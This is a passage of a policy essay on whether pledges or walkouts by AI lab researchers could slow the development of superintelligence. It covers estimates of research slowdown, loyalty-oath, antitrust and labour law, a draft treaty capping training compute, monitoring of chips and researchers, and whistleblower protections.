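People who favour leaving reply that worried employees who stay contribute their skill to the race. Safety research often makes products better. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for instance, was partly an attempt to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots far more attractive to customers. A safety researcher can therefore speed up the race without working on a project meant to make models more powerful.

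Worried employees also lend the company legitimacy. Carlsmith raises this objection to his own decision to join Anthropic, writing that safety researchers who join may "signal an inaccurate degree of endorsement" and lead people to trust the company too much. He published his reservations partly to prevent that. Before joining, he also agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his work there and could otherwise write freely in his own name. These terms give him more freedom to speak than many employees have, but he concedes that social pressure and lack of time may still keep him quiet.

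Money can influence researchers' judgement as well as what they say. One commenter asked Carlsmith why someone who would help evaluate Claude's character should hold shares that might lose value if the evaluation went badly. An Anthropic employee answered that equity hardly affected their own decisions, and that friendships, status and a stable job probably biased them more. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith called the conflict real but decided to accept the shares for now, giving weight to what he could donate and to his own security and family.

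The two sides are probably each right about different jobs. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and his work made the models more powerful. When someone like him leaves, the AI race loses some skill, but the company may lose little of its caution. Hubinger's departure would reduce caution much more relative to how much it slowed development. A pledge could therefore require signers to stop work that makes models more capable but let them stay to do safety research.

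A pledge to do only safety research would be harder to apply than one that requires people to quit. Much research advances both safety and capabilities, so signers would have to judge each project separately, at a company that pays and promotes them for useful results. Many would probably decide that their favourite project counted as safety. Colleagues outside the company could help them judge, but only if the company let them know what the project was.

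### How quickly could a laboratory replace them?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the total staff of frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a laboratory that lost a fifth of its staff would take about two and a half to four months to grow by the 25 per cent needed to return to its old size.

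The laboratory would still be about that far behind its hiring plan unless it could recruit even faster. The estimates also cover all employees, including sales staff, and new researchers need time to become useful. But Coxon's move from OpenAI shows that companies can hire people who already know the work. A walkout across the whole industry would leave fewer such people for every company to hire, whereas a walkout at one laboratory would not.

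### How much slower would research be?

For a rough estimate of what a lasting loss of researchers might do, suppose research output varies with the square root of effective labour, meaning all the useful work that people and AI systems do. Doubling the labour then raises output by only about 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share computers. If a fifth of the researchers leave and AI does none of the work, output falls to √0.8, or about 89 per cent, of its former level, and a 24-month project takes about 27 months.

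If AI supplies nine-tenths of the effective labour and keeps working during the walkout, the same departures remove only 2 per cent of the total (a fifth of one-tenth). Output falls by 1 per cent, and the project finishes about a week late. The table gives two cases in between.

| AI's share of effective labour | Fall in the pace if 20% of researchers leave | Delay to a 24-month project |
|---|---|---|
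| None | 11% | 2.8 months |
| Half | 5% | 1.3 months |
| Three-quarters | 2.5% | 19 days |
| Nine-tenths | 1% | 7 days |

These delays apply only if the laboratory stays a fifth below its planned number of researchers for the whole two years. If it caught up after three months, even the first row's delay would shrink to about ten days.

The square root is only a convenient guess. Cunningham and colleagues show how to replace it with an estimate based on spending data. A company that spends its money well buys inputs until an extra dollar spent on any of them yields the same progress. Under that condition, a small cut in an input lowers research effort in proportion to that input's share of spending, so a 1 per cent cut in an input that takes up a third of the budget lowers effort by a third of 1 per cent. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of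 training models, which implies a cube root instead of a square root. Losing a fifth of researchers would then cut the pace by 7 per cent if AI did none of the work, and the project would take about 26 months.

In both versions, all progress comes from research. But AI models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which a walkout by researchers would not directly affect. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, while the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold. Research on algorithms would then account for a little over two-fifths of the combined growth. If only that part slowed by 11 per cent, the 24-month project would finish roughly one month late instead of three.

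### How much of the research does AI already do?

No laboratory publishes AI's share of its research labour, so we can't be sure which row of the table applies. In the surveys that Cunningham and colleagues collect, technical workers said in early 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's engineers put the figure at roughly four. If AI's work simply adds to what people do, doubled productivity means AI supplies half of the labour, and quadrupled productivity means it supplies three-quarters.

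Those answers are probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a controlled study of software developers in early 2025 found that AI slowed them down. But reliance on AI is clearly growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of research.

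Even with a fourfold gain in productivity from AI, the labour lost when researchers leave depends on whether others can take over their AI agents. If each researcher directs a group of agents and nobody else has time to direct them, the agents' output is lost too. Losing a fifth of the researchers would then remove a fifth of the effective labour, however productive AI had made them, and the first row of the table would apply. If the remaining researchers could easily take over the idle agents, the third row would be a better guide. A laboratory could test this by measuring how much output falls when researchers go on holiday, but none seems to have published such a measurement.

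### Can computing power replace researchers?

A laboratory that loses people might also compensate by buying more chips and running more experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing power can replace researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest computers can do some of the researchers' work.

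In their first model, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6 per cent in computing power per employee. Economists call this number the elasticity of substitution, and any value above one means the two inputs can replace each other fairly well. If researchers account for a third of research spending, a laboratory that lost a fifth of them could make up for the loss with about 11 per cent more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the computing power available for experiments triples each year, so the increase would take about five weeks.

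The second model produced almost the opposite result. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current AI models, and that these experiments become more expensive as the AI models grow. When they accounted for this, they estimated an elasticity of about −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that computers and researchers cannot replace each other at all.

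The second result could be good or bad news for the organisers of a walkout, depending on whether the laboratory is short of researchers or chips. If it has chips to spare and too few people to design experiments, losing a fifth of its researchers would cut the pace by a fifth, and a 24-month project would take 30 months. But if its researchers are already waiting for chips, those who remain would wait less, and the laboratory might slow down very little.

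Neither estimate settles the matter. Both rest on 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. That assumption looks doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the first model's elasticity fell from 2.6 to 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

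### When a few people matter more than their number

The nine-tenths calculation treats an hour of AI work as interchangeable with an hour of human work, so it understates a walkout's effect if some tasks still need a person. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work on a project, but so fast that half of the 24 months is spent waiting for people to choose experiments, check results and approve the next step. If a fifth of those people leave, the 12 months of waiting become 15 and the project takes 27 months, as it would if AI did none of the work.

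*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formally models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of which only people can do. Once those human tasks limit progress, adding more AI labour helps less and less. In the model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as the technology improves, so a walkout would have less effect the longer its organisers waited.

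Researchers often say that AI lacks taste, so choosing which experiment to run may be one task that needs people. But their advantage may be disappearing. Cunningham and colleagues describe a comparison by Anthropic of decisions about AI research made by human researchers and by Claude. The company's Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for earlier Claude models.

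Senior staff's authority may stay valuable for longer than their taste in experiments. A company can let AI choose an experiment, but it will probably want a person to decide whether to spend a fortune on a training run or release a model. Other staff may be the only people who know why an earlier run failed. If the most senior staff are the most worried, a pledge could attract the people who would be hardest to replace with AI or new recruits. But they also tend to own the most shares, and may believe they can do more good by using their authority than by giving it up.

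A walkout would lose most of its force if AI could keep accelerating its own development without any growth in the number of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15 per cent for each one-point gain on an index of AI ability. For a recent figure, they spread the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's engineers over Claude's 16-point improvement since February 2025. That works out at 9 per cent a point, or less if the engineers exaggerated. By this very rough estimate, laboratories still depended on their staff in 2026, though Cunningham and colleagues think the productivity gain per point has been rising.

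### Would the leaders keep their lead?

The effect of a three-month delay depends on how far ahead the leading laboratories are. One estimate from May 2026 put the least trusted laboratories two to five months behind them. If staff walked out only at the leading laboratories, and the leaders' next project took 27 months instead of 24, they could lose most of a five-month lead or all of a two-month one. If AI did enough of the work to hold the delay to a week, they would keep nearly all of their lead, but the walkout would have gained almost no time.

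The followers might slow down too, because they learn from what the leaders publish and sell. But nobody knows by how much, and a company with no one left ahead of it to imitate could still spend more.

Uneven signing makes the problem worse. Carlsmith expects safety-minded researchers to be concentrated at Anthropic, so a larger share of staff would probably sign a pledge there than at companies whose staff worry less. Suppose 20 per cent of researchers leave the most careful laboratory, 5 per cent leave each of its rivals, and AI does none of the work. By the square-root calculation, the careful laboratory's project takes 26.8 months and its rivals' projects take 24.6, so it loses about two months relative to them. The conditional walkout would limit this imbalance because it requires a minimum number of signers at every laboratory.

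## Can a pledge be legally required, and can anyone check that it is kept?

If a law made the staff of every AI laboratory take the same pledge, careful companies would no longer lose more people than careless ones. An American state probably couldn't require a pledge strong enough to matter, because the courts have mostly upheld oaths that demand very little. But a legislature could ban the work itself. Inspectors can't see what a researcher is thinking, but they can count computer chips, so a ban on large training runs would be much easier to check than a pledge.

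### What American courts allow

The First Amendment restrains governments but not private companies, so the leading cases concern teachers, professors and other public employees. Oklahoma made its employees swear that in the previous five years they had not belonged to any organisation on the US attorney general's list of subversive groups. In *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law because it treated people who had joined innocently like those who knew what the group was for. In a 1966 Arizona case, the Court added that even knowing membership wasn't enough unless the member also shared the group's illegal aims.

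Other oaths failed in court because it was unclear what they required. A Washington state law made teachers swear to promote respect for the flag and the country's institutions "by precept and example". Staff and students at the University of Washington sued, and in *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964) the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not make people risk their jobs or a perjury charge over so vague a promise about the future. A conscientious teacher might avoid legal criticism of the government to be safe. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Court struck down New York rules that treated Communist Party membership as evidence of unfitness to teach, writing that the First Amendment does not tolerate laws that cast "a pall of orthodoxy over the classroom".

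The main case that went the other way concerned a research sociologist named Richardson, who lost her job at Boston State Hospital in 1968. She had refused to swear that she would "uphold and defend" the federal and state constitutions and "oppose the overthrow" of the government by force or other illegal means. A lower court thought the second promise was too vague, since it might oblige her to fight a coup. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, four to three, in *Cole v. Richardson* (1972). The majority read both promises as a general commitment to live by the constitutional system, much like the oaths the Constitution prescribes for the president and other officials.

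The majority could uphold the oath because it did so little. They quoted an earlier description of it as "no more than an amenity", and found that the state could prosecute someone only for lying while swearing it, not for later failing to "live up" to it. Massachusetts had prosecuted nobody in the 24 years since it passed the law. But the state could dismiss anyone who refused to take a valid oath, without a hearing. About a fifth of American civilian workers were then subject to some kind of loyalty requirement, according to *Constitutional Law—First Amendment—Loyalty Oaths—Vagueness Standard Relaxed for "Affirmative" Oaths*, a law review note on the case.

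European judges have put more weight on how a government treats a person who fails to meet the requirement. In the 1970s and 1980s, German states dismissed some teachers for activity in the Communist Party, on the grounds that civil servants owe loyalty to the constitution. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the duty of loyalty but ruled, by ten votes to nine, that dismissing one such teacher was disproportionate. She had done nothing wrong in the classroom, and a teacher who loses a state post in Germany has few other places to teach.

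### A state oath against superintelligence

If California required every researcher at its public universities to swear, "I will not develop superintelligence," a computer scientist who wanted to keep the promise would have to know what it covered. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test a system for that ability in advance, though the definition may fairly describe what they fear. The scientist also couldn't tell whether a paper on cheaper ways to train ordinary chatbots counted as development. She might drop the paper to be safe, which is the kind of self-censorship that worried the judges in *Baggett*.

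California's lawyers would cite *Cole*, in which the majority refused to parse ordinary words like "oppose" too closely. The oath may survive if it is only a general statement of good intentions, but then a researcher who swore it sincerely in January and joined a superintelligence project in June would not have committed perjury. If the state could dismiss or prosecute her for joining, the oath would be more than a statement of intentions, and the objection to vague promises would apply again.

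More precise wording would solve this problem. Computer scientists measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, and the draft treaty sets a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. An oath not to take part in any larger run would be about as clear as Kellison's promise never to help make nuclear arms.

Even a precise oath would compel people to speak, and American courts treat compelled speech very differently from a ban on conduct. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. Governments can require public employees to affirm their support for the Constitution, but the judges in *Cole* justified this by pointing to the oaths in the Constitution itself, none of which concerns AI. Courts would almost certainly strike down an oath that required people to profess a belief, such as that superintelligence would endanger humanity.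 A state could avoid this problem by banning the training run itself, because people who disagreed with the ban could obey it without having to say anything.

Banning research is legally harder than banning a training run, since researchers work largely by writing and talking. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. It is still unclear whether this doctrine, known as "born secret", is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court. A ban on publishing better training algorithms would raise the same question, and the government's argument would be weaker because the algorithms also have many harmless uses.

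### When refusing together breaks competition law

Voluntary pledges can break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. A good motive is usually no defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to quote a price until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and a profession could not overrule that decision.

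The second important case began in 1983, when about 100 lawyers whom the city of Washington, DC, paid a set fee to defend poor people agreed to take no new cases until the city raised the fee. The city gave in within weeks. The lawyers said that better pay would mean better defence for their clients, which may well have been true, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that they had illegally fixed prices. The Court distinguished them from civil-rights campaigners who had boycotted white merchants in Mississippi to seek equal treatment, because the lawyers stood to gain financially.

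An engineer who signs a pledge not to build superintelligence looks more like the campaigners, because she isn't seeking a higher fee and may lose a very large salary. Companies that agree to slow down are in a weaker position, since each would save the cost of a training run without fear of falling behind.

Four subscribers to AI services made roughly this complaint in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They filed it on 18 September 2026 in a federal court in northern California and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Six days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs call this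 an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI "could kill us all", but thinks this will happen if profit-seeking companies control safety through private deals.

No court appears to have ruled on the claims as of early December 2026. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, since rivals can legally behave alike without one. Four executives publicly praising the same idea is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that anyone has received a worse product.

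Whatever its outcome, the lawsuit could affect people considering a pledge. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged agreement to a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories, apparently *Pacing the Frontier*. A lawyer is now using even that petition as evidence against the signers' employers, and a company's legal department could easily cite this as a reason to discourage staff from signing anything stronger.

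Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies could start without one. The Trump administration was unsympathetic to a broader request for an exemption, as the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

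Lawyers disagree about how much the companies need an antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the contributing experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance from regulators. According to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), the two federal antitrust agencies were already rewriting their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue for a bill to protect companies that work together on security risks.

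Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state can authorise coordination that federal antitrust law would otherwise forbid. Courts have long allowed this when the state clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises the private parties who carry it out. A slowdown that companies arranged among themselves would not qualify if the state only approved it. State supervision would also at least partly answer Rowley's objection to private deals.

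European competition law gives professions somewhat more latitude. In *Wouters* (2002), the European Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid its members to form partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the judges accepted that the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for lawyers to do their job properly, a fairly similar argument to the one the American engineers had lost with.

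### What labour law protects

Employees who jointly refuse to do certain work have some protection from antitrust law that companies lack. Since 1914 American law has declared that human labour "is not a commodity", and antitrust law generally does not apply to workers who act together in a labour dispute. They lose this protection if they combine with employers or other outside groups to restrain trade. Help from management, even from sympathetic executives, is therefore risky for the organisers of a walkout. OpenAI helped word the July letter, which was harmless because the letter was a petition, but similar help with a work stoppage could make the stoppage look like an agreement between rival companies.

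It is less clear whether a quarrel over superintelligence is a labour dispute. The closest precedents involve American dockworkers who refused in 1980 to handle Soviet trade, in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. In one case, the Supreme Court held that the refusal was still a labour dispute despite its political motive, so a federal law against injunctions in such disputes applied. In another, it held that the union had illegally boycotted an importer with whom it had no quarrel. Staff who walked out on their own AI company would avoid that problem, because their quarrel would be with the company itself.

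The National Labor Relations Act also forbids employers to dismiss staff for acting together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied this to seven machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop. But they were complaining about their own working conditions. An engineer who leaves because the product might kill everybody could argue that she and her colleagues are among the people at risk, but a judge might not accept this. The Act doesn't give supervisors this protection.

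American law generally doesn't protect employees who keep working but choose which of their duties to perform. So the mildest-sounding option in the May 2026 walkout proposal, coming to work but doing only safety research, may be the easiest for employers to punish. A complete walkout has a better chance of protection. Rules elsewhere may be stricter. In Britain, where some DeepMind staff have discussed research strikes, a union must first hold a ballot, and the dispute must mainly concern matters such as pay, working conditions or the allocation of work.

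### Ways to give a pledge legal force

A researcher's public promise is usually not a contract, because nobody gives her anything in return. Someone who broke the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons would face no legal penalty. To create one, an employer, a professional body, a funder or a legislature would have to use its own authority to enforce the promise.

| Means | Who could be punished | For what | Usual penalty |
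|---|---|---|---|
| Employment contract | The employee who signed it | Doing work the contract rules out | Dismissal, perhaps damages |
| Professional licence | Licence holders, and people who practise without one | Breaking the profession's rules, or working unlicensed | Fine, suspension or loss of the licence |
| Condition on a grant | The researcher or institution that took the money | Spending it on excluded work, or lying about this | Repayment, loss of funding, damages for fraud |
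| Criminal ban | Anyone the country's law reaches, including companies | The banned act | Fine or prison |

A contract is the easiest of these to arrange but probably the least useful at a frontier laboratory, because only the company could enforce it, and the company wants the work done. It would also end with the job. California, where many AI companies are based, voids most contracts that restrict what work people can do after they leave. Such a clause would make more sense at a university, which has no commercial interest in building superintelligence. Staff at an AI company would gain more from a clause that required the company to protect them if they refused work or spoke up, like the one drafted at Trondheim in 1971.

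Chinmayi Sharma favours a licence, which engineers would carry from one company to the next. The Dutch banker's oath already works partly this way, with an independent body that rules on complaints. But a legislature would first have to decide which tasks only a licensed person may do. People who train AI models come from mathematics, physics and linguistics, and some have no degree. A company could get around a narrow definition by giving the work to somebody it didn't cover, while under a broad one a student fine-tuning a small model at home might need a licence.

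Conditions on grants are well established, as the limits on stem cell funding show, but they too can govern only conduct, not belief. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the US government could not require health charities to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to get money for fighting AIDS. By the same reasoning, an agency could refuse to fund research towards superintelligence but could not make its grantees declare themselves against it. Grant conditions would have little effect on the frontier laboratories anyway, because they don't depend on grants.

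Only a criminal ban would apply to people who had never made a pledge, and they are the ones who defeat a voluntary pledge. A ban would also make the pledge legally unnecessary. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for punishing people severely over dangerous knowledge, as it provided for fines and imprisonment for unauthorised disclosures. The objection to a ban is that a legislature would have to define the crime clearly enough for engineers to know when they are committing it.

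### What the draft treaty would prohibit

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty is the most detailed attempt so far to turn one into rules. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and either of the two could veto decisions.

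Countries would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller ones would need no permission. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the treaty's limit.

To enforce the limit, the coalition would track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the treaty's own figures, a 16-chip cluster performs about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so it would take two years at full speed to reach the ban's limit, or about four at a more realistic half speed. Anyone trying to break the rules with unmonitored chips would have to wait that long or combine many small clusters.

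The treaty would also restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its abilities or cut the computing power it needs
- ways to spread training over many scattered sites, or otherwise evade the limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A technical body would sort this research into work that countries must monitor and work they must forbid. The ban would also cover funding, hosting, teaching and publishing forbidden work. AI research for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

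Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and would rather avoid it. But if better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed by two-thirds every year, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and the coalition would eventually have to inspect people's home computers. They don't want that and doubt it would be possible.

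Criminal penalties would reduce this progress but might not end it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress varies with the square root of effort, as in the earlier walkout estimates, a tenth of the effort would still produce about a third of the progress. One chip would then match 16 after eight years instead of two and a half. With 1 per cent of the effort, it would take about 25 years. The square-root assumption may be badly wrong for so large a cut, but even the 10 per cent case would give the coalition several more years.

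The draft acknowledges that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to accept the treaty, and that it would mean giving up America's technological lead, forgoing useful AI and exposing some secrets to inspectors. It also acknowledges that a government could abuse the tracking of researchers, but argues that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny. It expects the treaty to become harder to enforce the longer governments wait. The first version, from 2025, relied on the assumption that existing models could not contribute much to AI research, which now looks doubtful.

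### Watching chips and watching people

Chips are a good thing to inspect because they are expensive, physical and hard to make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Large clusters also use a lot of electricity. Without having to ask engineers what they believe, inspectors could install cameras, measure the power going in, and rerun part of a declared job to check whether the owner described it honestly.

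Research leaves far fewer traces. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that used fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing. That is less than half the smallest cluster the treaty would monitor. He thinks experiments on this scale are effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so someone developing them in secret would eventually want more chips, and would then be easier to catch.

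A government has to watch people to catch small experiments directly. Scher lists 28 measures that might help, and some are very intrusive. Officials could interview researchers, search their homes and files, record what they do on their work computers, or make them work in secure rooms without their phones. He also includes polygraphs, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening staff. Researchers at monitored organisations might have to submit their papers for approval before publication. The treaty would also provide for tracking where people work after they stop doing restricted research.

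The research staff of the top AI companies is small enough to interview once a year. Scher and colleagues put it at roughly 5,000 people, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, but some 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and tens of millions have basic technical knowledge. Watching those tens of millions would take a police state. Scher warns that bad actors could use his measures for political repression. The warning deserves to be taken seriously, because the Californian loyalty oath quickly turned into a test of obedience.

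One of Scher's proposals would detect forbidden methods without monitoring researchers. Before a large training job could run on monitored chips, inspectors or an automated system would review its code for methods that were unknown when the treaty began. A researcher could devise a new algorithm in private, but she couldn't use it in a large training job on those chips without revealing it. This seems to me the best compromise in the paper, though it would not find a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

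Monitoring researchers becomes less useful every year as AI automates more of their work. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project needs chips and a copied model but hardly any experts, so inspectors may have nobody to interview. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, though it works only on computers that inspectors know about.

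### Whistleblowers

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. The draft treaty would void any confidentiality agreement that stopped people from reporting violations, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. The regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rotblat's idea of societal verification went further by making reporting a duty.

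California already has a narrower law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It forbids frontier AI developers to punish employees for reporting dangers, or to silence them by contract, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports.

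An engineer who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, may notice a danger before the safety staff do, but this law probably would not protect him because of its limit on who is covered. An older California law protects employees in general, but mainly when they report something illegal. In the European Union, the AI Act extends general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act.

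These laws do little to enforce a pledge not to build. Developing superintelligence is legal in California, so the attorney general could not act against a colleague for breaking such a pledge. There is also no hotline for objections to the whole enterprise, such as Coxon's.

### What could an inspector do with a pledge?

A researcher's pledge gives inspectors neither a declaration to check nor a right of entry. Nuclear inspectors check a government's declaration of how much uranium it has and where by visiting sites and taking measurements. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member country can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, although none has ever done so.

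If an inspector had a list of 500 people who had promised not to develop superintelligence, she could probably find out where most of them work. That would be enough to show that a signer who is now a schoolteacher isn't developing it at work. For a signer at Google, she would also need to know what the project was, what the model could do and who would use it, and the company has no obligation to tell her. The signers at AI companies, who most need checking, would therefore be the hardest to check. She also couldn't rule out a signer running a small experiment on a rented computer at the weekend. Even if she established that all 500 had kept their word, she still wouldn't know whether any of the thousands of qualified people who never signed were developing superintelligence.

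Scher's list includes a measure that resembles a pledge. Companies would periodically submit statements, signed by five or more employees from different departments, that no forbidden research was under way or planned. He models it on an American law that makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts and face criminal penalties if they knowingly lie. Such a statement gives an inspector more to check than a sincere promise about the future, because it can already be false on the day it is signed. Scher thinks the statements would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary, who would presumably choose the signatories carefully or hide the research from them.

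Organisers of a voluntary pledge could borrow the idea without waiting for a law. Each signer could publish a short statement once a year, naming their employer and describing their work in general terms. A colleague who had also signed could confirm it. Someone who stopped publishing statements would at least attract questions. But most AI companies require their staff to keep information about unreleased models secret, so an engineer at a frontier laboratory could publish a useful statement only if the company agreed.
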